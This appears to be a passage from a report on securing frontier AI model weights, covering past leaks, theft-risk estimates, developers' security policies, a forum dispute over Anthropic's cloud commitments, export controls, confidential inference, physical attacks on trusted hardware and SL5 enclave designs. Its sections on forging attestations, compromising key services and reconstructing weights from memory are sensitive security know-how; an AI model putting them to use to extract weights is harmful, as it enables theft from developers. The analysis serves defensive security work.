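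RAND counted two leaks of leading models by mid-2024. Meta had sent its model to outside researchers who applied for it, and somebody posted it online about a week after the announcement. Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak of its model on an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, and neither leak required a break-in. The leaks are better evidence for limiting the number of organizations that hold the weights than for limiting the number of sites.

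These cases are little evidence of how a state would steal closely guarded weights, and RAND's count of leaks stops in mid-2024. Public reports since then give only a minimum, because victims don't always notice or report a theft. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the hacker had acted alone. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

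According to RAND, almost 12 percent of the more than 20,000 US data breaches that government bodies have made public involved a physical element. If the same share applied to theft of weights, a 5 percent shared risk would go with a physical risk of about 0.7 percent across all of a company's sites. With seven sites, that would be about 0.1 percent each, close to the lower *p* in the table. But the 12 percent covers all kinds of organizations and records, and it leaves out local employees who steal data electronically.

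A thief who can get in with a fake email has no reason to pay a technician. If developers protect their accounts and software much better, attackers who still want the weights will turn to buildings and local staff. Suppose a company cuts its shared risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent while each site's own yearly risk, *p*, stays at 0.1 percent. Going from three sites to thirty then raises the total yearly risk from 0.8 to 3.4 percent, more than quadrupling it. With the shared risk at 5 percent, the same expansion raises the total by about half. The number of sites therefore matters most to companies whose accounts and software are best protected.

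## What do company policies and government rules say about where weights may be held?

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon set out how well each company should protect its models' weights, but don't limit how many sites, countries or operators may hold them. Each company decides where it can provide that protection. Governments have taken more interest in location, and in 2025 the United States came within two days of requiring licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world.

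### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The other three companies have similar documents:

| Company and policy | Version | Protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | At least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" protections, aimed mainly at thieves who don't work for a state |
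| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Layered defences, restricted access, monitoring and audits for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3, September 2025 | RAND's SL2 for models that could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | First version, February 2025 | Amazon's own security systems and practices, for models that Amazon develops |

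Amazon's framework doesn't cover Claude or GPT-5.6, although Amazon runs both on Bedrock. The protection of those weights depends on Amazon's general security and its private contracts with the developers.

Google DeepMind's framework most clearly affects which buildings can hold weights, because an ordinary cloud region meets RAND's physical requirements for SL2 but may not meet those for SL3 or SL4. However, these levels are recommendations, and DeepMind recommends just SL2 for a model whose only danger is helping hackers.

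For each danger, Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4 across the industry, while its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic supports the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

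If Anthropic had to meet SL4 for such a model, it would probably have to stop serving the model from many ordinary cloud regions. Under its own plan, it can keep using those regions as long as ASL-3 protections apply there.

The protections Anthropic introduced for its model weights in May 2025 include limits on outgoing data, which make it slow to copy out a large file. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve sensitive actions, controls which programs can run on staff computers, and follows a formal process for changing its systems. In October 2024, Anthropic published a longer, non-binding list of plans, which included planting fake weights to catch thieves, giving researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and searching its premises for hidden surveillance devices.

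Most of these measures guard against stolen passwords, careless employees and malicious software, which threaten the weights however many sites hold them. They offer less protection against a site operator's own staff. For example, a limit on outgoing data is a strong defence against a distant hacker, but the company that owns the building may control the network equipment that enforces the limit.

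The July 2026 policy contains little about other companies' buildings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing its security measures and how well they work, but it may remove details about the organisations it works with. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the security works.

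### Did Anthropic break its own policy by using cloud data centers?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was breaking its security promises because its weights could not be safer than the cloud companies that hosted them. He published the post in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer Claude.

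Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" for models that needed ASL-3 security. These attackers included criminal and terrorist groups, employees, corporate espionage teams, and state programs that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic.

It excluded some attackers, including states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders," meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

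Habryka's argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams.
2. Claude's weights are in ordinary data centers that belong to these companies.
3. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, for example, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the weights loaded onto a different machine.
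4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic therefore isn't protected against a type of attacker that it promised to resist.

Habryka based the second step on the long lists of cloud regions where customers could use Claude. Such lists can greatly overstate how many regions hold a model, but the argument works if each company kept the model at even one site, and both Amazon and Google were certainly running Claude somewhere.

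The case against Microsoft was weaker. Claude on Foundry at first ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, so these sales did not require giving Microsoft a copy of the weights. Habryka had taken the announcement to mean that Anthropic was sending its weights to many Microsoft data centers, and added in a postscript that Microsoft's security was generally known to be substantially worse than Amazon's or Google's. He concluded that many less capable attackers could now steal the weights, but said he was "really not confident" about this.

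For the fourth step, Habryka pointed to an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, which describes what data centers would need to do to protect weights from people with physical access. Most of these measures weren't standard practice, and he took Anthropic's call for them as a sign that its own data centers didn't fully have them. This is some evidence, but a company can also recommend measures it already follows.

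Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, and he had long considered its security commitments "unrealistically aggressive." He did not think hosting the weights this way was especially reckless.

### Anthropic's answer

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for any of the deployments Habryka named. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

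Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights even if their senior executives wanted to. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton replied by email that the May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. That reply relies on the policy's exclusions and doesn't settle whether the theft would be technically possible.

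Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also thought the threat was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at the then-current level of AI capabilities. His main worry about models of that generation was that terrorists, acting alone or in small groups, might misuse them. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that risk.

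### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic promised to stop corporate espionage teams but excluded insiders with access to the machines. The promise therefore doesn't cover a cloud company's staff who have such access if they count as insiders, though it may if they count as outsiders.

Karnofsky based his reading on a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including outside contractors and vendors. He argued that such people pose similar problems wherever they work. They already have access, and the company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small.

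Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and expected that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders with such access.

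The two men were counting different groups. A technician who can open a server has access to a system that processes the weights, but may not be authorised to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky later explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and said he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems instead. He counted partner employees with only physical access among the attackers covered by Anthropic's promise. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

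After that, the two sides agreed that the wording of Anthropic's promise covered most people with physical access to a server, but they still disagreed about whether those people could extract the weights. Another participant argued that well-built cloud systems prevent this, citing Amazon's servers, which Amazon designed so that its own staff could not access customers' data. Habryka answered that hardware has a long history of flaws that attackers can exploit once they can physically handle it, and that data center equipment wasn't yet secure enough to prevent such attacks.

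### How likely is an executive to order a theft?

Habryka guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Split evenly, the 6 percent is about 2 percent per company, the same as the operator risk in the earlier example of how thefts might add up. But it is one person's guess about attempts, some of which would fail.

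A critic answered that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives could go to prison and that Microsoft had far more to lose than to gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case in which 30 percent of a company's share price depends on having the best model. Stealing Claude's weights would make the company 10 percentage points more likely to have the best model, with a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The expected gain would be 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft would be profitable on average if getting caught cost less than 30 percent of that value.

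This shows that a theft could make financial sense for shareholders. But the executive who orders it would get only a small part of the gain and might go to prison. Habryka responded by citing Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which managers took enormous risks for what he thought was a much smaller prize.

Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, among other attackers, and that promise applies even if an attempt is unlikely. A company that wants the weights to build a better model of its own has more reason to steal them than most.

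### What the text supports

Habryka has the stronger argument about the word "insider." In the changelog for version 2.2, Anthropic justified the exclusion by referring to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft," which would be an odd description of the executives of three other companies. Anthropic's list of attackers also listed internal employees separately from corporate espionage teams. One participant searched RAND's 2024 report for "insider" and found that almost every mention concerned only employees, though one phrase might include other people.

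The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore couldn't excuse poor security by pointing out that Amazon owned the building. But this requirement doesn't settle whether Amazon's own executives count among the attackers the standard is meant to stop.

The policy's wording gives less support to the claim that Anthropic broke it. Weights can be highly protected against "most attackers" even if some attackers could steal them. The ordinary technicians whom Karnofsky considered covered might be unable to extract the weights without help from their managers. Nobody in the discussion demonstrated a theft, and nobody outside Anthropic could check its security arrangements with its partners. It is plausible that Anthropic broke the policy, but the public evidence doesn't establish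 it.

Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replacing the word "insider," or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the policy. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026. The July 2026 version no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, and it doesn't define "insider." Its industry recommendations refer to "malicious employees and other insiders," which suggests that the term covers more than employees. Without the list, it would be much harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking the same promise today.

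The risk that Habryka described has probably grown since then, because Anthropic now also rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which develops the competing model Grok. If Anthropic serves Claude from those sites, a direct rival controls the buildings, as Google already does for the copies of Claude in its cloud. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, so a developer has to rely on contracts, the data center owner's reputation and whatever technical protection it can install.

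### Security standards for other companies' buildings

Detailed standards could make such arrangements easier to check, because a developer could require an operator to meet a published list of controls. In August 2026, RAND published a list for SL3 that has 262 controls addressing 31 attack vectors and a timetable of 6 to 12 months.

RAND's 2024 SL3 standard is a natural comparison for Anthropic's 2025 promise, because both address threats from criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and ordinary employees. A developer using somebody else's data center would need the operator's cooperation to meet SL3's rules on guards and shared machines, and would have to repeat the physical measures at every site.

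The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, published SP 800-239, a draft on AI data centers, in July 2026. NIST guidance normally binds private companies only through a law or contract, but federal agencies often write NIST standards into their contracts, so a final version could affect the cloud companies that serve those agencies. The draft SL5 standard is stricter and would keep the protected weights in an isolated network inside one facility.

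European rules are more specific about keeping track of copies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it agree to keep an internal register of the devices and locations that store the weights, and to limit physical access to data centers to people who need it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed.

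The register doesn't limit the number of locations, and companies don't have to publish it. But it makes a developer less likely to lose track of a copy, one of the dangers that led RAND to recommend gathering the weights into a few monitored systems. European officials could also ask for it when they check a company's security.

### US export controls on weights

Export law can restrict sending a model's weights abroad, putting the chips that run it in certain countries, or letting certain people use it. A company that copies its weights from Virginia to Mumbai has sent them abroad, even if it owns both servers. A customer in Mumbai who queries a model in Virginia receives only text, and the weights stay in Virginia.

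In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on chips and model weights, often called the diffusion rule. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Open-weight models were exempt because anyone can download them. The rule also made an exception for trusted companies in 18 allied countries, including Ireland and Japan.

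Under this rule, a developer could have served such a model from Dublin or Tokyo fairly easily, but would have needed special permission to put the same weights in India or the UAE, which were not on the list of allies. The permission requirement could have applied to AWS's Indian copies of GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, if those models were above the threshold, and to any frontier model that OpenAI wanted to run in Abu Dhabi.

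Under the rule, American cloud companies that wanted a general permit to build data centers abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 25 percent outside the United States and its listed allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. These limits applied to chips, so a company with the necessary licences could have stayed below 7 percent in each of several countries and still kept a copy of the weights in all of them.

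The limits never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. Its AI export program instead encourages companies to put more American AI infrastructure abroad.

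The government intervened again in June 2026, when an export directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within days of Fable 5's release. Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July.

Anthropic's response suggests that the directive concerned who could use the models more than where their weights were. If the only problem had been copies abroad, Anthropic could have had Amazon delete the Stockholm copy and kept serving Fable 5 from Northern Virginia. When service resumed, AWS listed the model as active in Ireland and Tokyo as well as in the United States, which is weak evidence that the government accepted copies abroad.

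Keeping the weights in the United States would make it easier to comply with a rule like the one of January 2025. But a restriction on access, such as an order to stop serving foreign customers, would affect a developer with one site in Virginia just as much as a developer with thirty sites around the world.

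## Can a copy be protected in a building someone else controls?

A developer that serves its model from Amazon's or Google's data centers would ideally give those companies a copy of the weights that they can run but not read. Ordinary encryption protects the weights only until they are decrypted for the chips to use. Researchers have found ways to calculate with data that stays encrypted, but these methods are far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a design for private AI services, cites one system that produced about 0.2 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 minutes.

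The practical alternative is confidential computing, which makes the weights readable only inside a protected part of the machine. Companies call it confidential inference when they use it to run AI models.

### How confidential inference works

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), is the most detailed public description of such protection by a frontier developer. Its design assumes that an attacker may already control everything outside the protected environment, including the machine's operating system, the network and the storage.

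The hardware must block all other software, including the operating system, from accessing the protected environment's memory. It must also switch off the debugging features that programmers use to watch a program run, and be able to produce an attestation, a signed proof of which software is running.

A copy of the model then starts up like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file to the cloud company's storage.
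2. A machine at the serving site starts a small program, the loader, in its protected environment. The loader contains no secrets. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and of the software that started before it.
3. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys, a public one that anybody can use to encrypt a message and a private one that decrypts it. It sends the public key and the signed fingerprint to a key service, which is a server that controls the key to the weights.
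4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips, which start answering requests.

Someone who copies the stored file or intercepts the messages gets nothing readable. A replica needs the key service only when it starts, so the service could be on another continent without slowing down any answers.

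This arrangement would help a developer that stops renting a site. If Anthropic left SpaceXAI's data centers, for example, its key service could refuse further requests from there, and the encrypted files left behind would be useless. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep an encrypted file for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

### What the developer still has to trust

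| Step | What has to be trustworthy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | The developer's own systems | A readable original or backup remains somewhere else |
| Isolating the loader | The hardware, and the software that divides a machine among customers | A design flaw, or tampering before delivery |
| Attestation | The hardware maker's signing keys | Someone who obtains a signing key can forge the proof |
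| Releasing the key | The key service and everyone who can change its rules | A stolen administrator account approves the thief's software |
| Running the model | The loader and the people who built it | A bug or hidden feature sends the weights out |

The location of the key service matters a great deal. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own, which already works with its protected environments. But the company has physical and network access to that service and could bypass its rules. A thief who took over the developer's cloud account could also find the encrypted weights and change the rules to decrypt them.

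The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company. It then has to protect the connection and write its own software to check attestations, which is difficult to get right. The strictest option is to create the key inside the protected environment and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this, but it is awkward to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage.

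If the cloud company builds the loader, the developer can't be sure that the loader has no hidden way of revealing the weights. The companies can address this by both inspecting the source code, building the loader separately and checking that the two builds are identical. The developer must also remove old loaders from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, and the key service would send it the key.

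A small loader makes all this easier to check. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a version the company was working on. Most of the serving software would sit outside the protected environment, where engineers could change it often. That software would send its work to the loader, which would accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed.

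Anthropic called this early research. Encrypted memory would guard against some physical attacks, but the features needed to share it with an AI chip weren't yet well established. Until they were, Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers "to maintain security at the physical datacenter and in hypervisor software," which divides a machine among customers. So in mid-2025, the security of the weights still depended on the cloud companies in the two places where those companies have the most control. This matters to the dispute over whether their executives could order a theft.

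### Does Amazon's zero-access promise cover weights?

Amazon has deployed some of these ideas on a large scale. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025) describes how Mantle, the software that runs models on Amazon Bedrock, keeps out Amazon's own staff. They can't log in to the machines because AWS doesn't install the usual tools for doing so, and every software update needs a valid signature to run. According to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, both addresses where customers can send requests use Mantle, so the design should apply to Claude and GPT-5.6.

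The central promise is that no operator can access "customer data, such as inference prompts or completions." AWS repeats that wording in *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*, a later post for government agencies. Fröhlich and Söldner, in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, a report for the German technology site heise, also took the promise to cover inputs and outputs. Claude's weights belong to Anthropic, the model's supplier, so they aren't customer data in this sense.

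AWS says much less about weights. The Mantle post mentions them once, to explain that the services handling them have signed proof of the software they run. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" but doesn't explain how Mantle protects them.

The better evidence concerns Nitro, the hardware and software that Amazon's cloud machines run on. AWSInsider (2024) quotes a company post that lists model weights among the data an infrastructure operator must be unable to access. In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026), an Amazon engineer, claims that no person or system can read the memory of a customer's machine. Mantle uses Nitro's attestation, so it presumably runs on Nitro machines. If employees can't read prompts in a machine's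 memory, they shouldn't be able to read the weights there either.

AWS's explicit promise therefore covers prompts and answers, while its public case for protecting weights relies on Nitro's general design. That design probably prevents ordinary administrators from accessing loaded weights. But AWS doesn't explain who controls the key to the stored weights, or whether Anthropic could refuse to release it. Anthropic's staff have no access to Bedrock's machines, so they can't log in and check, though a private contract may give the company other ways to do so.

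AWS also decides which software updates to sign. The signing requirement stops an employee acting alone from installing a program that copies weights, but not a group with the authority to approve one. The strongest outside check that Wilson lists is a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group, which supported AWS's claims about Nitro but predates Mantle. In 2026, AWS added 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematical proof that a new part of Nitro keeps customers' virtual machines apart. The proof is impressive evidence against an attack from a neighbouring customer, but it doesn't cover who approves updates or what a technician could do with a server.

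### What Nvidia's chips protect

Nvidia builds confidential computing into its Hopper and Blackwell chips. The chips encrypt data as it travels from the server's main processor and across NVLink, Nvidia's fast links between neighbouring chips (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026).

The weights are not encrypted in the chip's own memory because encryption would slow the chip down too much. Instead, the chip restricts which programs can read them. *OpenPcc* describes this memory as encrypted, but Jain and colleagues give a more specific account and cite a study of Nvidia's system.

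According to the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the memory isolation and checks on code in Nvidia's Blackwell chip also depend on the protected environment of the server's host processor, usually made by Intel or AMD. A flaw in that processor could therefore undo the protection on the Blackwell chip. The draft adds that current chips can't stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to leak data.

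Whether the protection covers a whole rack depends on the chip generation. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest protected group available is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links a full rack of chips. Nvidia only began shipping Vera Rubin in August 2026, so most chips in use are older. Even with Vera Rubin, traffic between racks uses ordinary network links that Nvidia's protection doesn't cover, and a single machine without the feature leaves a gap in the protection.

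These limits matter less for protecting weights than for protecting customers' privacy. A model like Kimi K3 fits in one eight-chip server, and each chip keeps its share of the weights while it runs. The traffic between racks is mostly intermediate results. But a developer has to make sure the weights are encrypted whenever they are sent, including when a new replica loads.

Companies don't use these features everywhere mainly because they slow inference. Jain and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, for an extra delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent, and say that most inference runs without the protection as a result. A chat answer that takes ten seconds would take one or two seconds longer, which is five to ten times the delay from moving the model to another continent. If each chip also handled proportionally fewer requests, a company using 2.5 gigawatts for serving would need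 another 250 to 500 megawatts, and the upper figure is more than half the power of Colossus 2.

*OpenPcc* reports a lower overhead, a single-digit percentage of the chip's computing time, but this figure covers only the software the researchers added. They measured it with a small Llama model on a Hopper chip and deliberately left out the overhead of the hardware's confidential mode. Neither source measures a frontier-sized model on Blackwell, where the overhead could be quite different.

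### TPUs and Trainium

Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers who want to use every available chip need to know whether these offer the same protection.

| Chips | Protection described in public | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Encrypted links, restricted access to chip memory, attestation | Nvidia, and Intel or AMD for the host processor |
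| Google TPU | TPUs combined with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, attestation | Google, and AMD for the host processor |
| Amazon Trainium | Isolation by the Nitro machine around the chip | Amazon |

*OpenPcc* criticizes Private AI Compute, Google's service for processing people's data privately on TPUs, because Google both runs the service and vouches for the hardware. The paper's comparison table contradicts this by giving Google the top rating for separating the two roles, perhaps because AMD vouches for part of the system. Google publishes neither the source code nor the finished program for others to inspect. The service protects users' data, so it doesn't show how Google protects Claude's weights.

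AWS's public claims about Trainium concern the machine rather than the chip. AWSInsider quotes the company as saying that no employee can access data that customers send to AI chips, including Trainium. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call attaching an ordinary AI chip to a protected environment "not airtight," because the data travels to the chip unencrypted. This may or may not apply to Trainium, since AWS could protect the chip's links in some other way.

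Google and Amazon each supply the chip, the building and most of the proof that the arrangement is safe. That is acceptable if the developer mainly fears hackers or rogue technicians. If the developer fears the cloud company itself, proof from Nvidia or AMD is more useful, because the company that owns the building can't issue it alone.

Strong protection on Nvidia chips does little good if a thief can reach the same weights on a less secure platform. A developer could reserve its best model for the platforms it trusts most. That would be expensive for Anthropic, which is short of chips and relies heavily on Amazon.

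### Attacks on the machine itself

All of these protections are weakest against someone who can handle the server. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used physical access to defeat the protected environments of Intel or AMD server processors. The equipment for each cost less than about $1,000. TEE.fail, published in October, worked on recent processors and let the researchers forge attestations. It also undermined the assurances from Nvidia's chips, because those assurances depend partly on the host processor.

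Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The manufacturers leave physical security to whoever runs the building, which does little to help a developer that wants protection from those same people.

A forged attestation is more dangerous than a leak from one server because it could cause the key service to send the key to a machine with no protection, possibly in another country. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a register of the machines it rents and releasing keys only to those. But the register wouldn't help if somebody tampered with a machine on it.

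The draft standard would require tamper protection for every part of an AI chip that holds readable data, including the memory and the parts that do the calculations. A chip might, for example, erase its contents when it detects interference. Such features take years to develop, so the draft urges developers to approach chipmakers during the design of new chips. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

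### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech propose a cheaper defence that works on existing chips. Their system, CloakLM, changes where the weights sit in a chip's memory, so that someone who copies the memory can't easily put the model back together.

They consider three kinds of attacker: one who controls another machine in the same data center, one who controls an AI chip connected to the same fast network, and one with physical access to the server. All three can copy raw data but lack the serving software's record of which piece belongs where.

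Attackers normally don't need that record because they can work out the structure from the raw data alone. Serving programs such as vLLM put each layer's weights in large unbroken blocks, usually in the order the model uses them.

CloakLM breaks up this order by loading the layers in a random sequence and scattering the weights across the chip's memory in 2-megabyte pieces, which it can reshuffle from time to time. It also fills the connection between the server's main processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which leaves less capacity for a thief to copy data out.

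The researchers tested CloakLM with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on mid-range Nvidia chips. They copied the contents of the memory and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer:

| Measure | Normal serving | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in unbroken blocks, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 91% | 2.4% |
| Largest model rebuilt in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | Less than 64 megabytes |
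| Time to copy out 48 gigabytes | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

They also simulated an attack that reads the data entering the chip. Under normal serving, it recovered a simple yes-or-no classifier perfectly. With the layers shuffled, the recovered copy's accuracy fell from about 90 percent to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

Jain and colleagues found that the defence did not measurably slow a running model's answers when they reshuffled the memory only occasionally. Each reshuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per chip. The extra traffic also slows loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. For K3's 1.56 terabytes, that would add about 29 minutes through one connection, or under four minutes if eight chips loaded their shares at the same time.

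The researchers acknowledge that the protection is much weaker than encryption. They want to make theft expensive, ideally as expensive as training an equivalent model, but their tests fall well short of showing that. An eight-hour attempt is short compared with the years a state could spend. Each 2-megabyte piece also remains readable, so a better attacker might find clues in them about how they fit together and avoid trying every order.

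CloakLM also depends on the security of the server's operating system, hypervisor and chip-control software. Anyone who controls one of these can read the record of where each piece of the weights is. CloakLM might therefore hinder another customer or a technician with special equipment, but it wouldn't stop a cloud company that took over its own hypervisor. It is most useful alongside confidential computing, because it makes the unencrypted weights in the chip's memory harder to use.

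### Which thieves would be stopped?

Confidential inference does most against thieves who work through software. In the table, it includes a key service that the developer controls and a loader that it has checked:

| Attacker | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Hacker who copies the stored weights | Stopped, unless they also get the key |
| Another customer in the same data center | Mostly stopped, except by an unknown flaw in the isolation |
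| Cloud administrator without physical access | Mostly stopped, for the same reason |
| Technician with special equipment | Slowed, but not reliably stopped |
| Cloud company's leadership, or a government that can compel it | Not reliably stopped, because it can order physical access |
| Thief with control of the developer's key service | Not stopped |
| Customer who trains an imitation on the model's answers | Not stopped |

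In the earlier example of ten sites and five operators, the yearly risk of theft was 15 percent if each operator added 2 percent. If confidential inference cut each operator's 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the total would fall to 6.9 percent, most of it from the 5 percent risk that all the sites share.

Confidential inference can also add to that shared risk. The same loader would run at every site, and a single key service could unlock the weights at all of them. A serious flaw in either would expose the model everywhere, even if the company used few sites. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs a key. This is practical for a model that runs on a fixed set of machines, but less so for a worldwide service that starts new replicas all day.

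A developer that mainly fears criminals and dishonest administrators could use this protection to serve from more ordinary cloud regions at a modest increase in risk. A developer that fears a state still needs to control who can touch each server, because a state can bribe or plant a technician and supply equipment far better than a university's. A hardware limit on how much data can leave the building over the network would slow theft by that route, but it would not slow a thief who physically carried the weights out.

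## What would serving from a few highly secure sites involve?

A developer that fears theft by a state can't rely on encryption in a building that somebody else controls. It could instead put its best model in a few buildings of its own, guard them heavily and answer every request from there. Two groups published designs for such buildings in 2026, one mainly for AI companies' internal work and one for running finished models. Neither group designed for a mass-market service, so a developer would have to loosen the designs to sell to the public this way.

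### Enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and chip providers. The draft standard lists security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, though they may not agree with all of it.

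The draft describes two networks, one inside the other. The outer one has no connection to the internet. It can join several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines, and each line runs through two encryption devices from different manufacturers in case one has a flaw. Inside this network are the weight enclaves, which contain the weights and every machine that works with them directly. The enclaves have stricter rules:

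- Each enclave stays within one facility. A company can have enclaves in several places but can't link them directly by network.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls the software.
- Anything too big for this limit has to leave on an encrypted drive that people carry.
- Only software that the company has tested and signed can run there, and programmers can't write and run code inside an enclave.

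The ban on direct links is a serious problem for training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly. It hardly matters for serving, because a finished model changes only when the developer releases a new version. Weights the size of Kimi K3's fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a company with three sites would need a few courier trips per release.

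The building's rules are based on American standards for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding blocks radio signals that could leak secrets. Staff enter through two interlocking doors and can't bring in wireless devices. Only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

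The draft is mainly intended for a company whose models do most of its AI research. It predicts that such a model will earn more by speeding up research than through sales to customers. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in her 2025 talk *Security* that it was still an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The draft allows inference, but only for the company's own staff and models.

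Public serving would conflict with the draft in other ways besides needing an internet connection. The company has to hold all outside data, including prompts, in a separate area until automated screening clears it, and people have to review at least a sample of what the screening flags. If a service received 100 million requests a day and the screening flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have to sample from 100,000 flagged requests a day. The draft also treats a model's answers as needing protection, because a rival could train an imitation on them, but a public service sends answers to anyone who pays.

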